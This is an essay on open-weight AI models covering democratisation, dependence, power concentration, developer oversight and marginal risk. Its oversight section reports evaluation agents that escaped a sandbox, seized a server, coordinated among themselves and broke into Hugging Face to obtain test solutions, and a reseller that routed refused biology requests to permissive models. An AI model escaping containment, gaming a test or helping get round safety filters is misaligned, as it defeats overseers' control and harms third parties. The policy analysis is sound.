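When a mother in Kenya texts a question to Jacaranda Health, she relies on an open-weight model she has no say over. Jacaranda can alter the model. Meta, which trained it, decided what to build and whether to release it. Supporters of open release often say that it "democratises" AI, and they apply the word to using a model, altering it, and deciding what to build and release.

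### Four meanings of democratisation

*Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) separates four things that AI companies meant by the term. Democratising use makes AI easier for many people to use. Democratising development lets more people help design and build it. Democratising profits spreads the money that AI companies earn. Democratising governance gives the people AI affects some influence over how others use, develop and share it.

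An open release does most to widen participation in AI development. Seger and colleagues list model sharing as one way to do this, but would-be developers also need computing power, skills and often someone to coordinate them. A release also widens use, mainly by letting many hosts compete on price. It does less to spread profits. Hosts can earn money from a model they didn't train, but the developer doesn't have to share its own earnings. Seger and colleagues suggest spreading profits through taxes or a "Windfall Clause", under which companies would promise in advance to donate part of any enormous profits.

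Governance is harder to judge. Emad Mostaque, then chief executive of Stability AI, defended publishing the company's image generator by warning against "a centralised, unelected entity" controlling the most powerful technology. Seger and colleagues note that he defended a way of spreading control but did not address who should make such a serious decision, which Stability AI made alone. A citizens' assembly might have chosen the same release or restricted the model, as governments restrict some medicines. Seger and colleagues therefore rank governance above the other three meanings, and suggest that people who only mean "available to everyone" should say "broad accessibility".

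Mostaque still has a point about some decisions. He argued that only the Vietnamese know what is best for people in Vietnam, and a Vietnamese company that holds the weights can decide for itself how the model speaks and what it will discuss. Other decisions mainly affect people who never use the model, such as the targets of fraud. Publishing weights lets many more people make those decisions, but it gives the people affected no more say in them.

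Developers can consult the public whether or not they publish weights. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) gives Meta's Community Forums and Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI as early examples. Meta has published the weights of many of its models, while Anthropic keeps its Claude models closed.

### How open weights could check the leading companies

A closed developer has less power over customers who can switch to an open model, which may limit more than the prices it charges. The open model has to be good enough to replace the closed one, and in July 2026 one nearly was. The Atlantic Council's *The best AI you can own is Chinese* reports that Kimi K3 ranked fourth in the world on a widely used index, behind Claude Fable 5 and two configurations of GPT-5.6.

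States also want protection in case they lose access, as Anthropic's customers did that June. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk* predicts that many countries will arrange reliable access to foreign models and keep domestic or adapted open models as a backup.

Open weights also let newcomers start from someone else's work. *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* describes an index of 139 government-backed AI projects outside the United States and China, 50 of which are building language models. Of the 40 that disclose their method, 19 adapt an open-weight model, 17 train from scratch and 4 do both, so more than half depend on published weights for at least some of their work. This is good evidence that open release makes it easier to enter the field, though it doesn't show that the resulting models can compete with those of the leading companies.

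### The objection about chips, clouds and data

In July 2026 a group of companies argued for open weights in a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The letter begins with open-source software, which volunteers and companies developed together and which now supports most of the internet. Widder, Whittaker and West (2023), in *Open (for Business)*, had already attacked the comparison between open-source software and AI. A programmer can rewrite open-source software on an ordinary laptop, but AI, they argued in a passage that Wladawsky-Berger (2023) quotes, relies on costly resources "currently pooled in the hands of a few large tech companies". In a later version of the paper, *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters*, they add that claims about openness often distract from this concentration.

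A customer who switches from a closed model to an open one may end up paying another large technology company to host it. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* names Amazon and Microsoft among the companies that can host Chinese open models. Many hosts buy their chips from Nvidia, so Nvidia can profit whichever open model customers choose.

The objection is much stronger for training a model than for running one. Someone who downloads weights doesn't have to pay for a training run, and can choose among dozens of hosts or buy chips. Chip buyers depend less on their supplier than model subscribers do, because they can keep using the chips they have even if Nvidia raises the price of new ones.

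Open weights may help new chipmakers. Cheung and Wang (2026) write in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that open weights give Chinese chipmakers a model to optimise their hardware for. With a closed model, the developer decides which chips to support.

Widder and colleagues are mostly right about data, because few developers publish theirs. Moonshot, for example, has not released all of K3's training data, according to Digital Trends' *China's Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. White House officials have also accused the company of training K3 on restricted Nvidia hardware and of distilling Anthropic's Fable, which means using Fable's answers to train K3. Moonshot had not publicly responded when K3's weights came out. If the accusations are true, one of the strongest open challengers depended on the American companies whose power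 it is supposed to check.

Open release therefore spreads the ability to run and adapt a model much further than the ability to create its successor.

### What it takes to run Kimi K3

Even running a model can require a lot of hardware. According to Moonshot's Kimi blog, K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes. To answer at a useful speed, the model needs to fit in the memory of accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI.

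An Nvidia H200 accelerator has 141 gigabytes of memory, so loading the model takes at least ten of them. Nine hold 1,269 gigabytes, which is too little. Ten hold 1,410, which leaves only 10 gigabytes for everything else, including the memory that each user's conversation takes up. Raymond (2026), in *2.8兆パラメータAI「Kimi K3」公開 動かすには1億円超級サーバが必要?*, puts the published files at about 1.5 terabytes, which would take eleven. He estimates that a practical system needs 12 to 16 H200s and costs 100 million to 200 million yen, or about $670,000 to $1.3 million at 150 yen to the dollar.

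K3's design reduces the computation needed to run the model, but not the storage. Moonshot divided much of the model into 896 "experts", and the model uses 16 of them for each piece of text. Digital Trends puts the active part at 104 billion parameters, less than 4% of the total. But different pieces of text use different experts, so the machine has to keep all of them ready.

The same calculation gives these minimums for other sizes:

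| Parameters | Size of the weights at 4 bits | Hardware needed to hold them |
|---|---|---|
| 120 billion | 60 gigabytes | A laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory |
| 1 trillion | 500 gigabytes | 4 accelerators |
| 2.8 trillion (Kimi K3) | 1,400 gigabytes | 10 accelerators |
| 10 trillion | 5,000 gigabytes | 36 accelerators |

The first row is no longer hypothetical. The Atlantic Council reports that manufacturers planned to ship more than thirty laptops in autumn 2026 with a new Nvidia chip and up to 128 gigabytes of memory. The last row may soon be real too. Alibaba said in September that it would develop models of 5 trillion to 10 trillion parameters, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech*. If the best open models grow faster than affordable memory, fewer people will be able to run them without a host.

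For now, the cost rules out almost all individuals and most small organisations. But Raymond considers it feasible for companies and research institutions, and it is far below the cost of a frontier training programme. Before publication, customers could use K3 only through Moonshot. Afterwards, an organisation with about a million dollars and some capable engineers could run its own copy, subject to Moonshot's licence. theCUBE Research describes the remaining obstacle as "capability, not permission". Publication does disperse power, but only to thousands of organisations at most.

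### Who will publish the next one?

An organisation that owns a copy of a model still depends on others for a better one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a July 2026 estimate by the UK's AI Security Institute that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capabilities. If all open releases stopped and closed models kept improving at the same pace, the best open model would be 16 to 19 months behind a year later, unless its users improved it themselves. A bank using it to defend its network against newer models would notice the difference, though a council using it to draft letters might not.

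Nobody has promised to keep publishing weights. The Manhattan Institute complains that American companies release open models voluntarily and one at a time, so developers can't plan around them. It proposes that Congress exempt AI companies from some antitrust rules so that they can cooperate on security. In return, the companies would publish capable models on a regular schedule after independent risk evaluations.

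Chinese companies have published weights more consistently because it has served their interests. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) credits openness with winning them trust and users around the world, at the cost of revenue. That trade-off is attractive to a company trying to catch up. It is less attractive once customers would pay for the model anyway, and Alibaba has at times kept its flagship models closed.

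The Chinese government can also intervene. On 16 October 2026 its commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. A developer would need a licence to export a model's weights if the model met any one of these conditions:

- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- Its training took at least 10²⁶ computing operations.
- It ranks among the world's top ten on a measure such as performance or use.

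K3 would meet the first condition, but the draft exempts weights that are already public. ChinaTalk says no released Chinese model is estimated to have met the second. The third could apply to almost any good model, whatever its size, because the draft doesn't specify which of the many rankings count.

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published the commentary *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* that month. The ministries were still taking comments, until 15 November, and planned "automatic" licences for open-source technology. Colville, in *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble*, thinks the key question is whether these licences would be mere paperwork or a means of control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, had noted in August that observers had been predicting a Chinese clampdown since DeepSeek's R1, but that the releases had continued.

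The draft would still let foreigners use Chinese models through apps and APIs. A column in the Indian Express, *China's AI export order is a switch, not a wall*, attributes this to leverage, since API customers still depend on a Chinese supplier, whereas transferring weights hands over control. China's commerce ministry gives a different reason, the risk that hostile groups could use the technology to attack critical infrastructure. That would also explain the distinction, because a supplier can cut off an abusive API customer. Under either motive, the officials who wrote the draft evidently believe that publishing weights gives away something that selling access does not.

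### Does control spread, or move to China?

Many organisations that have escaped dependence on closed American models now use Chinese ones. Rogin and Frankel, in *Washington is mobilizing to deal with the threat of Chinese AI*, report that Chinese models handle close to 60% of the tokens on OpenRouter. They warn that Beijing could gain influence over technical standards, safety rules and the political assumptions in software that governments and hospitals use. CFG, writing about European policy, argues that adopting these models uncritically replaces one dependency with another.

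Lawfare compares the situation with Ethiopia's telephone network. Ethiopia gave large contracts to Chinese suppliers without competitive bidding and agreed to repay the cost over more than a decade. It lost so much bargaining power that it later had to split the work between two Chinese companies to regain some. The comparison is a useful warning about how dependence can grow, but weights are easier to replace than a telephone network. A downloaded model brings no debt, an American company can host it, and its user can switch to another model without replacing physical infrastructure. The comparison would fit better if a country also bought Chinese chips and cloud services to run the model.

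Influence through the model itself is harder to escape. The Manhattan Institute points out that Chinese developers must follow Beijing's content rules, and reports that several of their models write less secure code for some users than for others. Users can try to correct a fault they know about by fine-tuning the model, but finding unknown faults is much harder, especially without the training data.

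An open Chinese model gives users control over their copy, but its developer still influences the model's defaults and successors. Whether a country becomes more independent depends on what the model replaces. A government that adds one to its American suppliers is less vulnerable to a cut-off by either side, but one that abandons every other supplier has mostly changed which country it relies on for the next version. Brookings (2026) recommends the first approach, which it calls "managed interdependence", because a few suppliers dominate every stage of AI from minerals to models and no country can realistically replace them all.

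### Could published weights help someone seize power?

A bigger worry than dependence is that someone could use AI to seize power or hold on to it illegally. Coups and dictatorships need the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers, censors and officials, and these people can refuse. AI that does enough of their work would weaken this protection.

Publishing the most capable models could make this worse. A military faction or secret police force that could not train such a model itself could download one and use it unobserved. A closed developer might notice such a customer and refuse to serve it.

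Anthropic, which sells closed models, warns that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI to repress their people or gain permanent military superiority. But it adds that it doesn't matter whether those governments' models have open weights, and that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to the Chinese army. Keeping American weights private would not stop the states Anthropic describes, because they can train powerful models themselves.

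The secret model also illustrates the opposing argument that exclusive access makes it easier to seize power. If only a president or a company's owner has a powerful model, then courts, journalists, opposition parties and rival parts of the army can't match it. With published weights, they could use a similar model to secure their networks, examine suspicious documents and coordinate a response.

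Open weights can narrow but not close the gap between a would-be dictator and everyone else. Even with the same weights, a government with 10,000 H200s could run a thousand copies of K3 at ten chips each, while an opposition party with ten chips could run one. The government would also have police and surveillance records. And publishing one model doesn't give the public access to a better one that its developer has kept back.

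These arguments compare open release with different alternatives. People who fear publication tend to imagine a closed developer that would turn away a would-be dictator, while people who fear exclusive access worry about the developer itself, or the government with power over it. Open release looks much more dangerous if outsiders can reliably detect and stop abuse by the people who run closed models, and much more like a necessary protection if they can't.

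## How much oversight do closed models get, and what remains after release?

A company that publishes a model's weights gives up most of its power to supervise how people use the model. How much this reduces safety depends on how well companies use that power while they have it, and on whether anyone can make them use it.

### Who can do what after publication

To deal with misuse, a company that runs a model for others can screen requests and answers, watch for suspicious patterns of use, ban accounts, report offenders, repair safeguards that fail, and withdraw the model. The table shows who can still do these things once the weights are public, and lists two more things that outsiders become able to do.

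| Power | Closed model | Open weights, on a hosting company's servers | Open weights, on the user's own machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screen requests and answers | Developer | Host | Only the user |
| Watch patterns of use | Developer, across all its customers | Host, across its own customers | Only the user |
| Ban an account | Developer | Host | Nobody |
| Report misuse | Developer | Host | Anyone who happens to find out |
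| Repair safeguards | Developer, for everyone at once | Host, for its own customers | The user, if willing |
| Withdraw the model | Developer | Host, from its own service | Nobody |
| Inspect the weights | Developer and anyone it admits | Anyone | Anyone |
| Repeat a test on an identical model | Developer and anyone it admits | Anyone | Anyone |

The middle column matters because many people use open models through hosts. A host sees the requests and can filter them, ban the sender or call the police. But many hosts offer the same model, so a customer refused by one can try another. Each host also sees only its own traffic, so if someone splits a project evenly across five hosts, each sees only a fifth of it.

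When a model runs on the user's own machine, the only safeguards left are those trained into it. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) concludes that enough fine-tuning can undo these safeguards in any model, so developers can only hope to make removing them more laborious. Most users wouldn't have to remove them themselves. According to CBS News, Hugging Face lists more than 8,000 models under a search term for versions with their refusals removed.

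Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases to show why the power to withdraw a model matters. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. If the open model gpt-oss-120b had shown the same faults, OpenAI could have published a corrected file, but it could not have recalled the old one, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

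Once a model is released openly, outsiders can examine it without an invitation. After DeepSeek published R1, for example, independent researchers could do safety research on a model close to the frontier. Mazin Gilbert, who directs the Linux Foundation's Agentic AI Foundation, argues in Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?* that everyone can see the flaws in open models, which makes it possible to fix them. CBS News reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks it at least as likely that open weights will make safeguards harder to develop.

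Gilbert's argument is familiar from open-source software, but it only partly applies to open models. A fix to ordinary software protects people because an attacker needs the victim to be running the flawed version. When the flaw is a weak safeguard in a model, the attacker runs the flawed version and has no reason to update it. So inspection helps most with flaws that endanger the model's own user, such as insecure code or hidden behaviour. It also doesn't reveal who is misusing the model, which a closed developer can find out.

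### What Anthropic caught

Anthropic publishes more about its enforcement than most developers, so it is a useful test case. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, nearly eight times the 1.45 million it reported for the previous six months. These totals cover every kind of violation, including use from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its models. Because one reseller can open thousands of accounts, we can't tell from these totals how many people misused Claude, or how dangerous any of them were.

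Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) is more informative. It describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for work that could support the development of biological weapons. Anthropic banned the accounts it found, but it does not claim that the scientists meant harm, and it notes that the same kinds of research can lead to vaccines and drugs. It withheld the names of the people, institutions and countries involved, which protects people who may be innocent but prevents outsiders from checking Anthropic's judgement.

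The safeguards performed very differently across the five cases. In May 2026 a filter blocked requests for help with a grant application. The application proposed research at a military institute into making the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic investigated and found a platform reselling Claude to dozens of life scientists in countries where the company doesn't sell it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and told governments and other AI companies.

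The platform's operator returned within days and then changed the software so that biology questions Claude would refuse went to other companies' more permissive models. Claude wrote much of the code, because the operator presented the task as a way to reduce unnecessary refusals.

In the second case, a researcher planning experiments on bird flu exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The filters partly succeeded. They blocked this work on the newer models, so the researcher had to use Anthropic's weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave mainly clerical help. In the third, Claude Opus 5 drafted an entire grant application on orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus. They hardly interfered in the last two cases, which concerned toxins, because Anthropic had designed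 them to keep known weapons away from novices, not to assess what experts might do with new compounds.

Filters alone would have stopped little of this. Anthropic found the cases by combining what users asked with signs of who they were, such as a disguised location, a military affiliation or an account shared by a dozen strangers. It now thinks the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is to vet users first.

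The five cases can't be used to calculate a success rate, because nobody knows how many Anthropic missed. Anthropic can't examine some traffic at all, because certain customers and partners use Claude under "zero data retention", which leaves Anthropic without a stored record of their requests. The reselling platform's users kept reaching Claude through such partners. A hospital might want the same arrangement for its patient records. Confidentiality therefore weakens oversight of closed models too, though Anthropic can change its terms if it decides the risk is too great.

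If the scientists had downloaded a model, probably nobody outside their laboratories would have known. Another case in the same report shows the limits of a closed developer's control. A subscriber, probably a consultant in Bamako, used Claude to build Mali's state intelligence service a surveillance platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards. Anthropic banned the account, which ended Claude's help with the design, but the ban didn't affect the finished platform because it runs on local models on the customer's own machines.

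### The break-in at Hugging Face

All of those cases involved customers. In July 2026 the threat came from inside a closed developer.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit security flaws. To measure its models' full ability, the company had switched off the safeguards that would normally stop such work and relied instead on a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be cut off from the internet. The agents (models that carry out long tasks on their own with software tools) ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype. OpenAI (2026) reported that the agents escaped the sandbox, inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to the test, and broke into Hugging Face's systems to get them.

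OpenAI had several chances to prevent this. The technical report that OpenAI later published gives the dates:

- **Late May.** An OpenAI team noticed an agent using an improvised message board, and instances of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool alerted staff to suspicious activity. They traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that nobody needed to stop it.
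- **5 July.** After an outage, staff discovered that agents had gained administrator-level control of a server in the research environment. They took the server offline and made repairs. Cyber evaluations resumed two days later.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again, by a different route.
- **11 to 13 July.** Agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. They copied four private code repositories.
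- **16 July.** Hugging Face disclosed the break-in without knowing who was behind it.
- **19 July.** OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its own side. It made the connection the next day, told Hugging Face, and went public on 21 July.

The victim had detected, contained and announced the attack before the company responsible knew about it. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to an earlier response. It also says that the safeguards on its public products would have flagged the activity as unsafe, which would mean that it was supervising its customers more closely than its own riskiest experiments.

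Once OpenAI understood what had happened, though, it deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and barred its researchers from using it, steps that no developer can take with a published model. It had been able to control the model all along, but the people with that control used poor judgement, and information didn't pass between them as it should have. OpenAI says that in early July the leaders responsible for detecting incidents didn't realize that the agents were communicating with one another.

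Supporters of open weights have their best evidence in Hugging Face's account of the attack. Its investigators wanted AI to help them reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 actions, but submitting the attacker's commands to Claude set off its safeguards. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the team then ran GLM-5.2, from the same Chinese family of models that Revolut uses, on its own machines. The analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and it didn't send the stolen passwords and keys in the log outside the company.

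Although Hugging Face's business is distributing open models, it drew a modest lesson from this. It advised defenders to have a capable model tested and ready on their own machines before an attack, and added that this was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Closed developers could also approve defenders in advance and relax the filters for them. OpenAI has such a programme, but admitted Hugging Face only after the break-in. Advance approval would help a large security team more than a small firm that first learns of the programme when it is attacked. However, such a firm might not have the chips to run GLM either.

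Developers other than OpenAI have also lost track of their models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. Meta has also disclosed a testing incident.

### Who supervises the developers?

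According to OpenAI, only its own staff saw the May and June warnings and decided whether the tests should continue. Closed developers have usually made such decisions internally. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, for example, it activated stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, as a precaution because the model had done better on its evaluations. Anthropic had written the threshold, run the tests and interpreted the results itself. A competitor with the same results would have been free not to add the safeguards.

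The US government sees some models before the public does. In May 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, made voluntary agreements with several leading developers for early access to their models, according to EY. In June President Donald Trump signed an order that lets companies submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land points out that this closely resembles a mandatory Biden administration requirement that Trump had revoked on his first day back in office. Because the new review is voluntary, companies can probably also ignore results they don't like.

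The public can't easily tell what these reviews achieve. Tech Policy Press calls the framework secretive and suggests that officials could publish the level of capability that triggers a review even if they keep the tests classified. Timing is a more basic problem, because OpenAI never intended to release the prototype that drove the attack on Hugging Face, and a review of models awaiting release would not have covered it.

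The next American measure did cover models in training. On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after Trump's preferred term for AI. The companies committed themselves to four layers of control:

1. Internal controls that monitor models during training and deployment, cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and keep models from breaking into other systems.
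2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator that checks the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives the reports and ensures that the company acts on them.

If OpenAI had properly followed such a plan in June, the people who handled the first alert would have been accountable to someone. An internal team with the authority to halt a test might have stopped the run. The accord therefore addresses a real weakness, at least in its written terms.

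The accord has no legal force. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. According to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the text accepts that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) interprets the accord as a turn away from the government scrutiny set up by the June order.

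The outside audit is the part of the accord most likely to tell the public something new, but its terms are vague. Business Standard's *US AI accord* observes that the government appoints no common auditor and that the companies need not use the same testing method. Two companies could therefore pass audits that examined quite different things. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who audits the auditors. It is a good question, though she has a stake in the answer because her firm sells AI assurance services. Companies also choose and pay their financial auditors, but the law sets the standards for those audits, regulators inspect the auditors, and investors in listed companies can read the results. The accord's auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, which a dominant owner may be able to replace.

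CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire the external auditors by the end of the month. They will also aim for their board committees to meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. It is too early to know how much the auditors will see or whether anyone outside will learn what they find.

The investigation of the Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what outside evaluators can do when a developer invites them. OpenAI brought in CrowdStrike, a security company, to check its account of what the agents had done. It also asked METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risks, to assess the models' behaviour and publish their own findings, along with the terms of their engagement. Publishing the terms lets readers see what the evaluators had permission to examine.

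But OpenAI still chose the evaluators, and they arrived after the damage was done. Nobody can independently repeat their work because OpenAI has locked the prototype away. OpenAI was right to do that, and evaluators of any dangerous model will need restricted access, but someone other than the developer could grant it. European law goes a little further by giving the European Commission some powers over developers, although the Commission got access to Anthropic's Mythos through an agreement with the company.

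### Supervision that answers to the public

Defenders of closed models can fairly say that publishing a model gives up oversight that society may need later. Anthropic learned of the five biological cases only because the requests passed through its systems, and it could then act on them, however imperfectly. If the public dislikes how companies use such powers, a legislature can still require them to report incidents, appoint the auditors itself, or give banned users an appeal outside the company that banned them. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, so errors are not rare. A legislature can impose similar duties on companies that host open models, but it can't easily do so for copies on private machines, because only the user operates them.

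Supporters of open weights can fairly conclude that today's closed developers have a lot of power to supervise their models but very little obligation to use it well. OpenAI could have stopped its tests on 27 June but didn't, and Anthropic's filters obstructed the victim of the attack. If closed weights are supposed to be safer because someone supervises the models, it is reasonable to ask for evidence that the supervision works. Most of that evidence currently comes from the companies themselves.

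This argument is strong support for making developers accountable, but weaker support for publishing weights. Anyone can inspect gpt-oss, but that didn't let outsiders see OpenAI's research environment in June. A developer that publishes every finished model can still run dangerous tests on unfinished ones. Published weights do let outsiders check a developer's claims about the model it released, and they provide a fallback for people whom closed developers refuse.

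The ability to supervise a model depends largely on who holds its weights, but whether that supervision is publicly accountable depends on who can see the evidence and who can order a company to stop. A closed developer could provide this accountability by admitting an evaluator that it neither selects nor pays, and that can publish its findings and halt an experiment. An open developer could do the same before releasing the weights. The White House accord calls for an independent evaluator but leaves the power to act on the findings with the company.

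## How much danger does an open release add?

When a developer gives up supervision of a model, the harm that follows depends partly on the release's marginal risk, or how much it adds to what people could already do. If a fraudster can get the same help from a search engine or last year's open model, the new release adds little risk.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the idea into a procedure. One of their own examples is the use of AI to find security flaws in software:

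1. **The threat.** The analyst says who would misuse the model, with what resources, and how. "Cyberattacks" is too broad, because finding flaws and writing malware need separate analyses. Here, a lone hacker, a small group or a state uses a model to search for flaws automatically.
2. **Existing risk.** Attackers have long had tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of odd inputs until something breaks.
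3. **Existing defences.** Defenders run the same tools on their own software, pay outsiders to report flaws, and layer their protections so that one flaw doesn't expose everything.
4. **Added risk.** The analyst asks what the open model lets attackers do beyond this. In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search for flaws with open models.
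5. **Ease of defence.** Defences can adapt. Language models can improve fuzzers, for example, and defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low. In a sixth step, they stated the assumptions behind that conclusion: defenders would continue to have better access to the best tools and would invest in using them, and the balance between attack and defence would not change dramatically as models improved.

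The same procedure led to a very different conclusion about fake sexual images of real people. People had been able to make such images with Photoshop for years, but a fine-tuned open image model lets someone with no skill produce them, often on a phone or laptop. Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk considerable and the defences poor. Open releases have already done serious harm in this area. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image models have since become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

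Kapoor and colleagues also checked seven earlier studies of misuse against their six steps, and found six of the seven incomplete. On their own, those six studies had not shown that open models increased the danger, though that doesn't make them wrong.

In the fourth step, an analyst can compare an open release with no release at all or with the sale of the same model through an API, and this choice can decide the answer. Zhang points out that comparisons need a shared baseline, which analysts often struggle to establish. A new open model that exactly matches a closed one doesn't advance what AI can do, but it may considerably increase what a criminal can do unobserved.

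### The American verdict of 2024

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department to report on the risks and benefits of open weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of that department, published the report in July 2024. The NTIA concluded that the evidence did not justify restricting open weights at that time, but did not rule out future restrictions. It advised the government to collect and evaluate evidence and be ready to act.

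That was a reasonable conclusion when researchers had little evidence of misuse in most areas. Since then, models have become agents that can carry out much of an attack themselves, and spies have used a model from an open-weight family in this way. Governments are still not well prepared to act on such evidence. Zhang writes that they recognise restricting release as one of the strongest safeguards but have no clear mechanism for deciding when to use it.

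### How far behind are open models?

The capability lag determines how long a dangerous ability stays only on servers that a developer can supervise. The most detailed estimate for hacking comes from *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 tasks. The easiest suited a technical person with little knowledge of security, and the hardest would normally need ten years' experience. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of that February, a lag of four months.

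AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model from November 2025, which makes the lag nearly seven months. AISI puts less weight on this result because it has only a few such networks. It also can't tell whether a model stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it couldn't sustain such a long task.

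Other estimates appear in AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* and in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, which also reports figures from Mozilla and Epoch AI.

| Estimate | What it covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, cited by Zhang | General capability | 6 to 12 months |
| AISI, trends report | General capability, from outside data | 4 to 8 months |
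| AISI, models of January to September 2025 | Hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, models of 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Open-weight models in general | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, autumn 2026 | GLM-5.3 against Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, late 2026 | Chinese models, as a forecast | Up to 9 months |

The nine-month figure is a forecast. Tom's Hardware expects the gap to grow because the United States has made it harder for Chinese developers to rent advanced chips abroad and American developers have become better at preventing distillation. If either obstacle proves easy to get around, the forecast will be too high.

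The other estimates differ partly because models don't improve evenly across skills. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged GLM-5.2 similar to a December 2025 model overall but to a February 2026 model at hacking. That put it six months behind overall and four months behind at hacking.

The methods also differ. AISI looks for an earlier closed model with similar results and counts the months between the two releases. Epoch can't have used that method for its later figure, because GLM-5.3 and Opus 5.5 came out within about two months of each other. It presumably converted the difference in their abilities into months of typical progress.

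Any estimate can also go out of date with the next release. AISI warned that its figure did not predict whether open models would match the large jumps in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made in April. The next major open model, Kimi K3, did not match them. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it reached step 17 of the simulated attack on average, against step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, but the network had no defenders watching it and had been built with a way through.

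The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. This is plausible because closed models often refuse to help with hacking, so a model trained on their outputs has fewer good answers to learn from.

However, all these figures may overstate the disadvantage to an attacker of using an open model, because UK AISI and CAISI switched off the American models' outer safeguards to measure their full ability. A criminal with an ordinary account would have to get past those safeguards, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. A model several months behind the frontier can therefore still be the best hacking tool that a criminal can use.

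### What Anthropic found in GLM-5.3

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3 in August 2026. It had trained the model specifically to find security flaws and had given selected security partners early access, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). In Z.ai's own tests, the model did better than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol at finding known flaws, but worse than both at turning flaws into working attacks.

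In September, Anthropic published its own tests in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), which concluded that the release significantly increased what malicious hackers could do. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3 and would gain if customers or governments came to distrust open ones. Its numbers are still worth examining because others can download the model and repeat many of the tests.

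The main comparison used ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine into working attacks. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts (12%) and Mythos Preview in 56 (14%). Anthropic had considered Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release. On 100 tasks from an internal Anthropic test, GLM-5.3 took full control of the target program in 4%, while GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none.

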